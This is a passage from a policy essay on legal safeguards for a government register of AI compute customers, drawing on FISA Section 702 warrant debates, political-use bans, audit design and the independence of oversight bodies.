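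The judge still let the prosecution keep the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. His second appeal was pending in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

The ruling is the only one of its kind, as Lawfare points out, and the surveillance court had held the opposite in 2024. It also concerned private emails, so it would give little support for requiring a warrant to search a register of names and chip-hours.

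### The 2026 renewal

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Members of both parties insisted on a warrant rule, and Congress extended the law by only ten days, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Congress later moved the expiry date to 12 June.

A bipartisan deal then fell apart. Seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on it (Bullis, 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). Democratic support collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead ODNI temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The House failed to pass an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

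Surveillance continued anyway because existing court approvals last until their own expiry dates, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court had reportedly given a one-year approval in March, so the agencies can keep collecting and searching without a warrant until 17 March 2027. If a compute register had a similar expiry clause, officials could keep using the register for months after Congress had refused to renew it.

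In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which may also carry the Chip Security Act. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that doing so would avoid a proper debate. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

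### Would warrants be too slow?

Officials say they often search for information about an American at the start of an inquiry, before they have the evidence a warrant requires. For example, a newly discovered terrorist might have been calling a number in Ohio. The person who answers could be an accomplice, a relative or an intended victim. An FBI agent cannot show probable cause about an unidentified person, and may have little time. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that a warrant requirement could not work in real time. Officials also argue that it would be perverse for the government to ignore a warning it already holds.

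The government also says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is a strong reason to keep the collection, but it has little bearing on whether to require warrants, which would apply only to searches for Americans.

Supporters of a warrant would let the agent first check whether the person had been in contact with a target, without reading any messages. Just Security calculates from government figures that this step would remove the need for 62 to 98 percent of applications. For the 7,413 terms in 2025, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The surveillance court issued fewer than 300 individual surveillance orders that year. It could probably handle another 150 applications, but 2,800 would require more judges. The uncounted searches would add to the total, while a single warrant covering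 all of one person's terms would reduce it.

The FBI's breakdown of its search terms helps show where a warrant requirement would cause problems. In 2025 it used 786 of the terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as the target of a foreign hacker, who could often consent to the search. Another 3,934 concerned people who were already targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, so agents would have at least some evidence to offer a judge. The remaining 2,700 or so would include the caller in Ohio. A warrant requirement would stop the FBI from reading some of the messages found with those terms, and eventually the agency would miss one that mattered.

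Just Security adds that judges could take over work that FBI supervisors, lawyers and auditors now do. An agent who runs a search on weak grounds may face discipline, but one who applies for a warrant on weak grounds is only refused. This is plausible, though a warrant application takes longer to write than a note to a supervisor.

The government's case against requiring a warrant is much weaker for a compute register than for intercepted messages. Officials who investigate smuggling could still search the register quickly. The warrant or court order would apply to agencies that want the data for another purpose, and they will rarely need it urgently to stop an attack. A chip invoice is also less likely than an intercepted message to contain a warning of one.

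### Ways around a warrant clause

A warrant rule needs emergency exceptions, and the evidence on existing ones is fairly reassuring. The 2024 Act lets the FBI run a batch of searches without a lawyer's approval in an emergency, and search purely for evidence of a crime when a life is at risk. The FBI reported using neither exception in 2025. It might use an exception to a warrant rule more often, since getting approval from a judge takes longer than getting it from an in-house lawyer. FISA's emergency rule for individual surveillance is a sensible model. The Attorney General can approve an emergency case at once but must apply to the court within seven days.

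Use of other exceptions can grow quickly even when their purpose is good. The FBI's searches to meet legal duties on evidence rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year. ODNI attributes such changes to the number and type of court cases, and some of these searches help defendants by finding evidence in their favour. But drafters should expect any exception to be used more than it was in its first year. An exception for "foreign intelligence" would be far more dangerous in a compute law, because everything in a register of foreign chip customers is arguably foreign intelligence.

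More simply, the regulator could voluntarily send another agency a copy of the register, or give it a login for a joint task force. The other agency could then search the register itself, so a warrant clause that covers only requests to the regulator would not apply.

An agency can also buy data. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers can give the government, but generally lets them sell records other than content to private buyers. A data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information, can then sell those records to an agency that would otherwise have needed a court order. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told senators in 2023 that the bureau had bought phone location data in the past. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 to stop such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

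Compute records could be sold in a similar way. A cloud reseller might sell customer lists to a firm that estimates demand for chips, and an immigration agency could subscribe to that firm's database. There is no public evidence that this has happened with chip rentals, but a compute law would give companies an incentive to sell such records by making them collect more about their customers.

Finally, officials can turn to another legal power, which is why Goitein warned that new limits on Section 702 might achieve little. Days before the law lapsed, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

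### Terms for a compute law

A warrant clause that closed these routes would need at least the following terms:

1. **It applies to every search.** An official outside the register's own purpose needs the required order to search, filter or open a file, even if the official's agency already holds a copy. "Search" includes choosing a name from a list, so that a filter tool counts.
2. **It names the proof for each type of record.** Names and company usage need a court order based on specific facts about a serious crime. Content and records that track a person need a warrant. An official may not ask for everyone who fits a description.
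3. **It protects every customer.** The proposed Section 702 warrant would cover only "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and certain American organisations. The same wording here would protect the university but leave out its students on visas and nearly all the foreign customers the register exists to record.
4. **Its only emergency exception is an imminent threat to life.** The official must apply to a judge within seven days. If the judge refuses, the agency must delete what it found and may not use it.
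5. **It bans gifts and purchases.** The regulator may not volunteer files or lend access, and no agency may buy records that it would need an order to demand. Providers and their contractors may not sell records that they keep because of the Act.
6. **It is the only route into the register.** No other statute, subpoena power or executive order can replace the required court order or warrant, and all access ends on the day the register's legal authority expires.
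7. **It keeps improper evidence out of court.** Without this term, an agency could search first and plead good faith afterwards, and a customer in Hasbajrami's position could win the argument and still lose the case.

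## Can a law bar use against speech or political opponents?

A legislature can forbid the officials who run a register to use its records against speech or political opponents, and American law already contains several such bans. A warrant rule restrains other agencies, but these officials can search the register without a warrant, and they answer to politicians who may want to use it against critics. The bans are easiest to enforce when a breach shows up in a document, and much harder when somebody has to prove why an official acted.

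### How monitoring records could be used against speech

Suppose a news site rents 1,500 chips to run its own AI model, which it uses to search leaked documents, and publishes a series that embarrasses the government. Officials could use a register of large rentals to find out which compute provider the site depends on. They could then hint to the provider that its export licences would be approved faster if it dropped the site.

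Using monitoring against speech or political opponents would be illegal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech. The National Rifle Association had accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. But an appeals court later held that the regulator was immune from paying damages, so the NRA gained little from the ruling.

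AI companies' records could reveal who wrote a political text. If someone drafts an anonymous leaflet with a chatbot, the company may hold both the draft and a copy of the writer's passport. An official with one distinctive sentence from the leaflet could ask the company which account produced it. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain a civil-rights group's membership list, because exposure would deter people from joining. Identity checks on chatbots could produce a similar list of people who write about politics.

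Selective enforcement is probably the hardest abuse to detect. A rule that makes thousands of customers file ownership details will lead to thousands of small mistakes. If officials check only their critics' paperwork, every penalty they impose may still be legally correct. Before defendants who claim selective prosecution can see the government's files, *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) requires them to offer evidence that prosecutors spared similar people. A compute customer could rarely do this, because a confidential register hides who else made the same mistake.

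### Misinformation in a cloud-security rule

Lu reports that the 2024 BIS proposal on cloud customers listed generating misinformation as an example of malicious activity. The proposal does contain that wording, though in an odd place.

The Department of Commerce defined "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as those that seek to compromise computers, networks or the information on them, so publishing a false article does not qualify. The department also defined the AI models for which providers would have to report training. That definition includes large models that could help with malicious cyber activity, and its list of examples includes "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation".

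The drafters may have been thinking of fake messages that trick employees into giving up passwords, but "social engineering attacks", in the same list, already covers those. A court might still read the item narrowly, as misinformation that helps someone break into a computer. A broader reading would extend a computer security law to what a model writes. Any fluent model can write falsehoods, so the item does little to separate dangerous models from safe ones, but it gives a security agency a reason to take an interest in political content.

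The proposal did not define disinformation or misinformation. People often use "misinformation" for honest mistakes as well as lies, so officials would have to decide which claims were false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected by the First Amendment.

Under the proposal as written, the item could have triggered a report to Commerce about a foreign customer's training run, but it could not by itself have justified cutting off an account. To cut off an account, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to find malicious cyber activity under the narrower definition. The proposal also treated anyone located in the United States as a "US person", so the language lab's foreign students would not have counted as foreign customers.

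However, a foreign publisher training a large model could have been reported, which would also have affected American readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The training reports have since lost their legal basis, but the cyber emergency behind the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal remains in force because Trump continued it in March 2026. A future rule could easily copy the old definition. Its drafters should leave out the misinformation item or limit it to deception used to gain unauthorised access to a computer. Lu's recommendation to report only objective figures would also solve the problem, since a count of operations contains no opinions.

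### Four kinds of ban

| Law | What it forbids | Main exceptions | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1974) | Federal agencies keeping a "record describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" | A statute or the person allows it, or the record is pertinent to authorised law enforcement | The person described, if a US citizen or permanent resident, by suing |
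| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and related laws | Treating an American as a foreign agent, or investigating one, "solely" because of First Amendment activity | Any further ground is enough | The surveillance court, where the law requires its approval |
| Executive Order 14086 (2022) | Signals intelligence "for the purpose of" suppressing or burdening criticism, dissent or free expression | None for this aim, but the president can add to the list of permitted aims, secretly if necessary | People from approved countries, through a complaints process inside the executive branch |
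| Tax code, section 7217 (1998) | The president, vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer | The Attorney General is exempt; officials may forward a taxpayer's own request; the Treasury Secretary may make requests that follow from a change in tax policy | The Justice Department, by prosecuting |

The Privacy Act ban depends on what a file contains, so a judge can often check compliance by reading the file. In 2004 the FBI wrote a threat assessment memo on the editors of Antiwar.com, a website critical of American foreign policy. A field office declined to open an investigation, but the FBI kept the memo. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ordered the FBI to delete the memo because it no longer related to any law-enforcement activity.

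The editors waited 15 years for that result, and they might have lost in the D.C. Circuit, which held in 1996 that an agency may keep such a record if it was relevant to law enforcement when the agency collected it. Damages are also hard to get because the person must prove both an intentional or wilful breach and a financial loss.

Under this ban, Commerce could not normally note in a register that a professor was using rented chips to campaign against a senator. But it could still hold records of the professor's bill and chip-hours, which do not describe any speech, and an official could use those records to harass the professor.

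The "solely" clauses have worked less well. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2008 that the surveillance court had twice refused an FBI request for business records because the judges thought the facts were thin and the request implicated the target's First Amendment rights. The FBI then sought information in the same investigation with national security letters. The law on those letters contains almost the same "solely" clause, but the FBI can issue them without a judge, so it decided for itself whether it had complied.

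The word "solely" is also a poor choice, because an official who dislikes a protester can nearly always find a second reason to investigate. In a 2013 opinion, a surveillance court judge allowed an order even though an American's own conduct seemed to be protected speech, because the investigation also rested on other people's conduct. A compute customer would be similarly exposed if a business partner came under suspicion.

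Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed to reassure Europeans about American surveillance, has broader wording. Its ban on surveillance meant to suppress speech protects people of any nationality and applies even if suppression is not the only purpose. But a person who complains is told only that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, not which. When the European Commission reviewed the scheme in October 2024, nobody had yet complained through it. There is thus little public evidence that the ban has stopped anything. A president can revoke the order at any time. It also covers only signals intelligence, so it would not apply to a register that Commerce built from companies' reports.

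Section 7217 applies regardless of motive. A White House aide who asks for an audit of a senator's business breaks the law even if the senator is cheating on taxes. IRS employees who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general, and an offender can go to prison for up to five years.

The weak point is enforcement. No prosecution under section 7217 is publicly known. In May 2025, President Trump wrote on social media that the government would take away Harvard's tax-exempt status. It is unclear whether a public post counts as a request to the IRS. Any prosecution would also have to come from the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

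A compute law could adapt this rule by forbidding the White House and political appointees to ask anyone to search, investigate or stop investigating a named customer. But a president may have good reason to ask about a supplier to the Chinese military. The law could allow such requests in writing, through one office that logs them and sends a copy to an inspector general.

### The FBI's searches for protesters and donors

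The best evidence on political searches is an April 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which the government released in redacted form in May 2023. The court found that the FBI had repeatedly searched Section 702 data, the store of messages described earlier, for Americans it had no proper reason to look up. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023), a privacy group's summary, quotes the court describing a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries".

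In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, the FBI searched its records for terrorism-related information on 133 people arrested in connection with protests and civil unrest. Staff knew of no specific link between these people and terrorism.

In another case, an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department lawyers later found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search. Officials told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the candidate had challenged the incumbent and lost.

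The FBI also improperly searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, has argued that the bureau mistreated conservatives. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) notes that the court's examples suggest the failures did not favour one side. The Brennan Center likewise describes baseless searches for protesters "across the political spectrum", as well as for members of Congress, political commentators and journalists.

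A ban on politically motivated searches would probably have stopped few of these searches. The existing rule required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and staff broke it in cases with no obvious connection to politics. Even if the law had banned searching for donors on the basis of their politics, an analyst could have said, perhaps sincerely, that they were looking for foreign influence.

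A simpler rule based on the number of search terms would have been more useful. From 2021, the FBI required a lawyer's approval for any batch of 100 or more terms. Under that rule, a search for 19,000 donors would need approval, and so would a search for 133 protesters if run as one batch. The lawyer might still approve a bad search, but the analyst could not avoid review by claiming good intentions.

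The court approved the FBI's revised procedures and let it keep searching. A senior FBI official said the bureau had taken steps to hold the staff involved accountable. The April 2024 reform law requires the deputy director to approve searches about politicians and journalists, and it bars political appointees from the approval process. How well that safeguard works depends on who is deputy director. The post had usually gone to a career agent, but in 2025 the Trump administration gave it to Dan Bongino, a conservative commentator.

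It is hard to tell whether political searches have continued. The surveillance court's unpublished March 2026 opinion might show whether they have, but the government missed its September deadline for releasing it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*).

### Proving a hidden motive

Officials rarely write down that they are punishing a critic, and sometimes they may have no clear motive. In 2002 the FBI sent an agent to an anti-war rally in Pittsburgh. The bureau later told Congress, incorrectly, that the agent had been following up a terrorism lead. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that a supervisor had wanted to give a new agent something to do on a slow day. The protesters still lost some privacy, but a ban on political motives might not have covered the surveillance.

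Courts can sometimes uncover an official's motive from internal documents. When the Commerce Secretary tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, he said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the decision back because the stated reason appeared "contrived".

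That case relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions. Export-control decisions are mostly exempt from that Act, so a chip customer would not have the easier claim that officials' stated reason was false. The customer could still argue that officials had violated the First Amendment.

Two 2026 rulings on Anthropic show how far judges can disagree about motive. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

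On 27 August 2026, a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Officials had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A few days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Soon after the ban, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The judge thought officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

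The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, in a separate challenge under another supply-chain law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. In passages quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department included it in a $200 million contract award in July 2025 and acted against it only when it refused the contract term.

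Both readings are reasonable. The California case covered broader measures, which may explain part of the difference. A failed negotiation is a good reason for the department to stop buying from Anthropic, but a weaker one for stopping contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The breadth of a penalty can therefore be evidence of the government's motive.

Some of the judges found faults that did not depend on motive. The California court held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalty, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the question of speech. The other two judges upheld the exclusion, so procedural rules do not guarantee protection either, but they give a customer an argument that does not depend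 on an official's motive.

### Rules that limit officials' discretion

A numerical threshold applies equally to a newspaper, a bank and a campaign group. If every customer that rents more than a fixed number of chips has to report, officials don't have to decide which customers look suspicious. A legislature could still choose the number with a particular company in mind, but it would have to do so in public, and the rule would also cover that company's competitors.

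Once the reports arrive, officials regain discretion because they can choose whose to examine. The law could require them to check every report or a random sample. Random selection also protects honest officials. In 2022, news broke that the IRS had put James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had attacked, through rare and intensive audits. An inspector general found no misconduct and found that a computer had randomly selected tax returns for these audits. The IRS would have had a much harder time clearing itself if agents had picked the names by hand.

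Investigators still need to follow tips, so they will keep some discretion. Before an official opens a customer's file or restricts access, the law should require written reasons that identify the suspected violation and the evidence for it. An official can write a false reason, but a judge can compare it with earlier emails and with the treatment of similar customers. A judge can also check whether the reasons were written before the official acted. In the California case, the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three measures.

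Customers who depend on compute have the greatest need for review before a cut-off, since a news site that loses its computing access during an election gains little from winning in court a year later. The 2024 BIS proposal would have required the Secretary to investigate and consult other agencies before restricting foreign accounts, but those agencies also answer to the president. A better rule would give the customer notice, the evidence that officials can safely disclose, and a hearing before someone who does not answer to the president. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 would not have met this standard because it gave no specific details of the security concern.

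During an emergency such as a cyberattack, officials could suspend access immediately and hold the hearing within seven days. An official could abuse that exception to silence a critic in the last week of a campaign. The exception should therefore require evidence of an attack and should never apply because of what a customer has published.

These rules work less well for chatbot logs, because a company can't set a sensible reporting threshold for political prompts as it can for chips. The warrant clause proposed earlier would protect the logs better, because it rules out requests for everyone who wrote about a particular topic.

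A ban on political use is still worth including. It tells staff which orders to refuse, and it covers the official who follows every procedure but applies it only to opponents. The wording should avoid "solely" and make the government explain itself:

> No official may collect, search, share or act on monitoring records because of anyone's speech, political activity or association. If a person shows that such activity was one reason for an action, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

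The second sentence adapts a test from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a Supreme Court case about a teacher who lost his job after calling a radio station. The word "anyone" extends the protection to companies and foreign customers, whom the Privacy Act mostly doesn't cover. The person would still have to show that speech was one of the reasons. Anthropic showed this in one court but not in the other.

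## Who checks compliance, and what follows a breach?

Every limit described so far depends on somebody noticing when an official breaks it and somebody having the power to respond. Watchdogs who can read the files are often good at finding breaches. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found almost as many breaches in a small sample of FBI cases as the FBI had identified nationwide. But American watchdogs can usually only recommend changes, and President Trump has removed many of them since January 2025. Judges and Congress can stop misuse, but they often don't hear about it.

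### An audit chain for one improper search

Suppose an analyst at the chip regulator gets a call from a friend at the immigration agency, who asks which foreign students use the language lab from the earlier example. The analyst opens the lab's file, enters "possible diversion to China" as the reason and reads the students' names over the phone. The table shows what each part of a good audit system would reveal about this search.

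| Step | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every search | That this analyst opened the lab's file, and when | A search of a copy kept outside the register |
| Recorded reason | A claim about smuggling that somebody can check | A plausible lie that cites a real case |
| Sampling by an outside auditor | The lack of any link between the lab and a smuggling case | Most single searches |
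| Public counts | A rise in searches of universities, if such favours become common | Any single search |
| Notice to the customer | A suspicious sequence of a search and then a visa problem | Searches that a judge keeps secret |
| A body that can stop the use | Nothing new, but it can keep the names out of the visa case | Breaches that nobody reports to it |

The log is useful only if the analyst can't change it undetected. One solution is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If anyone edits or deletes an entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. An outside auditor who receives the latest hash every evening can detect the change, even if the regulator's own technicians made it.

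Random sampling is much better at catching repeated misuse than a single improper search. An auditor who checks a random 5 percent of searches has a 95 percent chance of missing any one improper search. The chance of catching at least one of *k* improper searches is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the share sampled. At 5 percent sampling, that is about 64 percent for 20 improper searches and 95 percent for 60. The auditor should therefore also check every search of the riskiest kinds, such as large batches, searches for news organisations, and searches for customers whose names appear nowhere in the case cited, which would immediately flag the language lab.

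Notifying people that they were monitored brings in someone who knows the facts. A professor, for example, knows that the lab has sent no chips to China, and may hear that a student has received a letter about a visa. An auditor would probably never connect the two. Federal wiretap law requires the government to notify people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days of the end of the surveillance, though a judge can postpone the notice. A compute law could allow the same delays, so that real smugglers would not learn about an open investigation.

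### What the national security letters review found

National security letters let the FBI demand phone, bank and internet records without going to a judge. They are a good test case for auditing compute monitoring because they mostly produce the same kinds of records as that monitoring, such as names, bills and login details. Congress ordered an audit of the letters in 2006.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) covered 2003 to 2005. The Office told Congress that its staff visited field offices in Chicago, New York, Philadelphia and San Francisco and read 77 case files containing 293 letters. They found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported, or 7.5 per 100 letters. Nearly a quarter of the files contained at least one.

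The FBI had identified only 26 possible violations in those three years, during which it made about 143,000 requests for records. One letter can contain several requests, and the auditors chose their four offices from the eight that issued the most letters, so the 7.5 percent rate may not hold for the whole FBI. But neither fact explains much of the gap between the auditors' findings and the FBI's own count. FBI staff were missing or not reporting most of their mistakes.

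Most of the violations seem to have been careless. FindLaw describes cases in which companies, because of poor communication, sent the FBI the contents of emails when it was entitled only to the correspondents' names. A passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests* says the review found no criminal misconduct but did find "serious misuses" of the letters.

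The auditors also found that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which asked for records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had requested a subpoena. An audit that looked only at properly logged national security letters would have missed the exigent letters. A compute auditor should therefore ask providers what officials have requested and compare the answers with the regulator's log.

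The FBI accepted the criticism and called the review "fair and objective" in its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007). It built a database to track the letters, and its inspectors checked a tenth of those issued from 2003 to 2006. They found possible violations in about 9 percent. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General rechecked some of those files for its 2008 follow-up and found violations that the FBI's inspectors had missed. A year after the first audit, some of the new safeguards were still not fully in use or tested, according to 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses*.

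*National Security Letters* (Grossman and Stimson, 2008), a Heritage Foundation paper, took a more favourable view, citing 84 possible violations in about 50,000 requests as evidence of strong compliance in 2006. That is under 0.2 percent, but the FBI reported the 84 itself, so the figure is comparable with the earlier 26 and not with the auditors' 7.5 percent. A compute regulator could also report a low violation rate if it did little checking.

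The audits improved the FBI's procedures, but the inspector general had no power to stop the letters or to make the FBI delete what it had wrongly obtained.

### American watchdogs since January 2025

An inspector general audits a department from the inside and reports to both its head and Congress. In January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons before removing one, and Trump gave neither.

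Eight of the fired watchdogs sued. Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but would not reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). She reasoned that they had not shown irreparable harm and that the president could lawfully fire them again after giving notice. PYMNTS reports that she paused the rest of the case, including their claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to remove officials.

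*Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) finds that the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024, and that the offices are producing fewer reports. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose office reviewed the national security letters, was not among the 17 fired. But the Commerce Department's inspector general would oversee a compute register, and a law that relied on that office would depend on someone the president can in practice replace at will.

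The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which earlier assessed the NSA's phone-records programmes, lost its quorum in early 2025. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. In April 2026 its staff published the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), in which they praised the programme and warned that the fall in FBI searches about Americans might cause the bureau to miss threats. Critics called it a "BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A board spokesperson replied that rules adopted in 2024, when the board still had a quorum, allow staff reports without one.

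The warning about missed threats is reasonable, since some FBI staff had admitted they were reluctant to search. However, the board used to publish its members' disagreements, and a single member cannot provide that sort of debate. In 2023, the board voted three to two to recommend that the surveillance court approve searches for Americans, with Williams in the minority.

Two of the removed Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that their removal was illegal because it would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board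 Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports that the court later put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop a president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Court declined in October to hear a fired labour board member's case.

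The privacy board's case was still undecided in mid-November. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) urged the court on 13 November to side with the removed members. Four days later, a D.C. Circuit panel considered removals from two small boards in light of *Slaughter*, according to Birle (2026) in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*.

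LeBlanc and Felten can argue that *Slaughter* concerned an agency with power over private companies. The trade commission writes binding rules, decides cases and brings lawsuits, whereas the privacy board only investigates and advises the government. But the law that created the board does not expressly bar the president from removing its members (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), so Walton had to infer that restriction from the board's design.

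A compute watchdog that only writes reports has a better chance of keeping members whom the president dislikes. If Congress also let it seal files or suspend searches, a court would be more likely to regard those as executive powers and let the president fire its members.

Career staff may be somewhat safer from removal. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the civil service laws usurp the president's power, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*. Protecting career staff matters for an audit because they maintain the logs and are often the first to notice a problem. But *Slaughter* did not settle their status, and a higher court could disagree with Furman.

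### The British commissioner and the power to refuse

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a post created by a 2016 Act, audits surveillance and has some power to stop it. The commissioner must be a current or former senior judge. The commissioner's inspectors examine how intelligence agencies and police use their surveillance powers. After a minister signs one of the most intrusive warrants, judges under the commissioner must also approve it. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years but generally cannot remove them without a vote in both houses of Parliament.

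The power to refuse warrants gave the commissioner leverage over MI5 that no American inspector general had over the FBI. But MI5's long delay in reporting its deletion failures suggests that even a powerful auditor needs direct access to the logs. The Home Secretary also funds the commissioner, so the commissioner depends on the executive, though less than American overseers do.

British law requires the victims of a "serious error" to be notified if the commissioner decides that notice is in the public interest. The error must have caused significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. An earlier commissioner reported cases where police searched innocent people's homes after somebody mistyped an internet address. Those people would qualify as victims, but the language lab's students might not, unless the search had already damaged their visa cases.

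The United States has no general data-protection regulator to check compliance. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act urgently needs independent oversight. After *Slaughter*, the safest way to provide that oversight is probably to divide it among multiple bodies.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could inspect the logs. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But GAO could not order the regulator to stop, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A federal court, whose judges a president cannot fire, could instead receive GAO's findings each year and decide whether to let the regulator keep searching the register.

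Judges may be reluctant to halt searches after a breach. The surveillance court let the FBI continue after finding that it had searched for protesters and donors. A compute law could specify the consequences in advance. For example, an official who ran an improper search could lose access for a year, and the regulator could lose the power to run batch searches until it had fixed the fault.

Congress could also suspend searches of the register, except in urgent smuggling cases, whenever the auditor's post has been vacant for 60 days. A president who fired the auditor would then have a reason to find a replacement quickly, though not necessarily a good one. For a watchdog, this would be better than a quorum rule, which the Congressional Research Service suggests as a way to limit presidential control because an agency without enough members cannot act. Under a quorum rule, firing members of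 a watchdog such as the privacy board disables the oversight while the surveillance continues.

### Criminal penalties and damages

Tax law has some of the strictest penalties for misusing government records. An official who wilfully discloses a tax return can go to prison for up to five years, and one who only looks at a return without permission can get up to one year. In January 2024 Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, received a five-year sentence for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people to news organisations.

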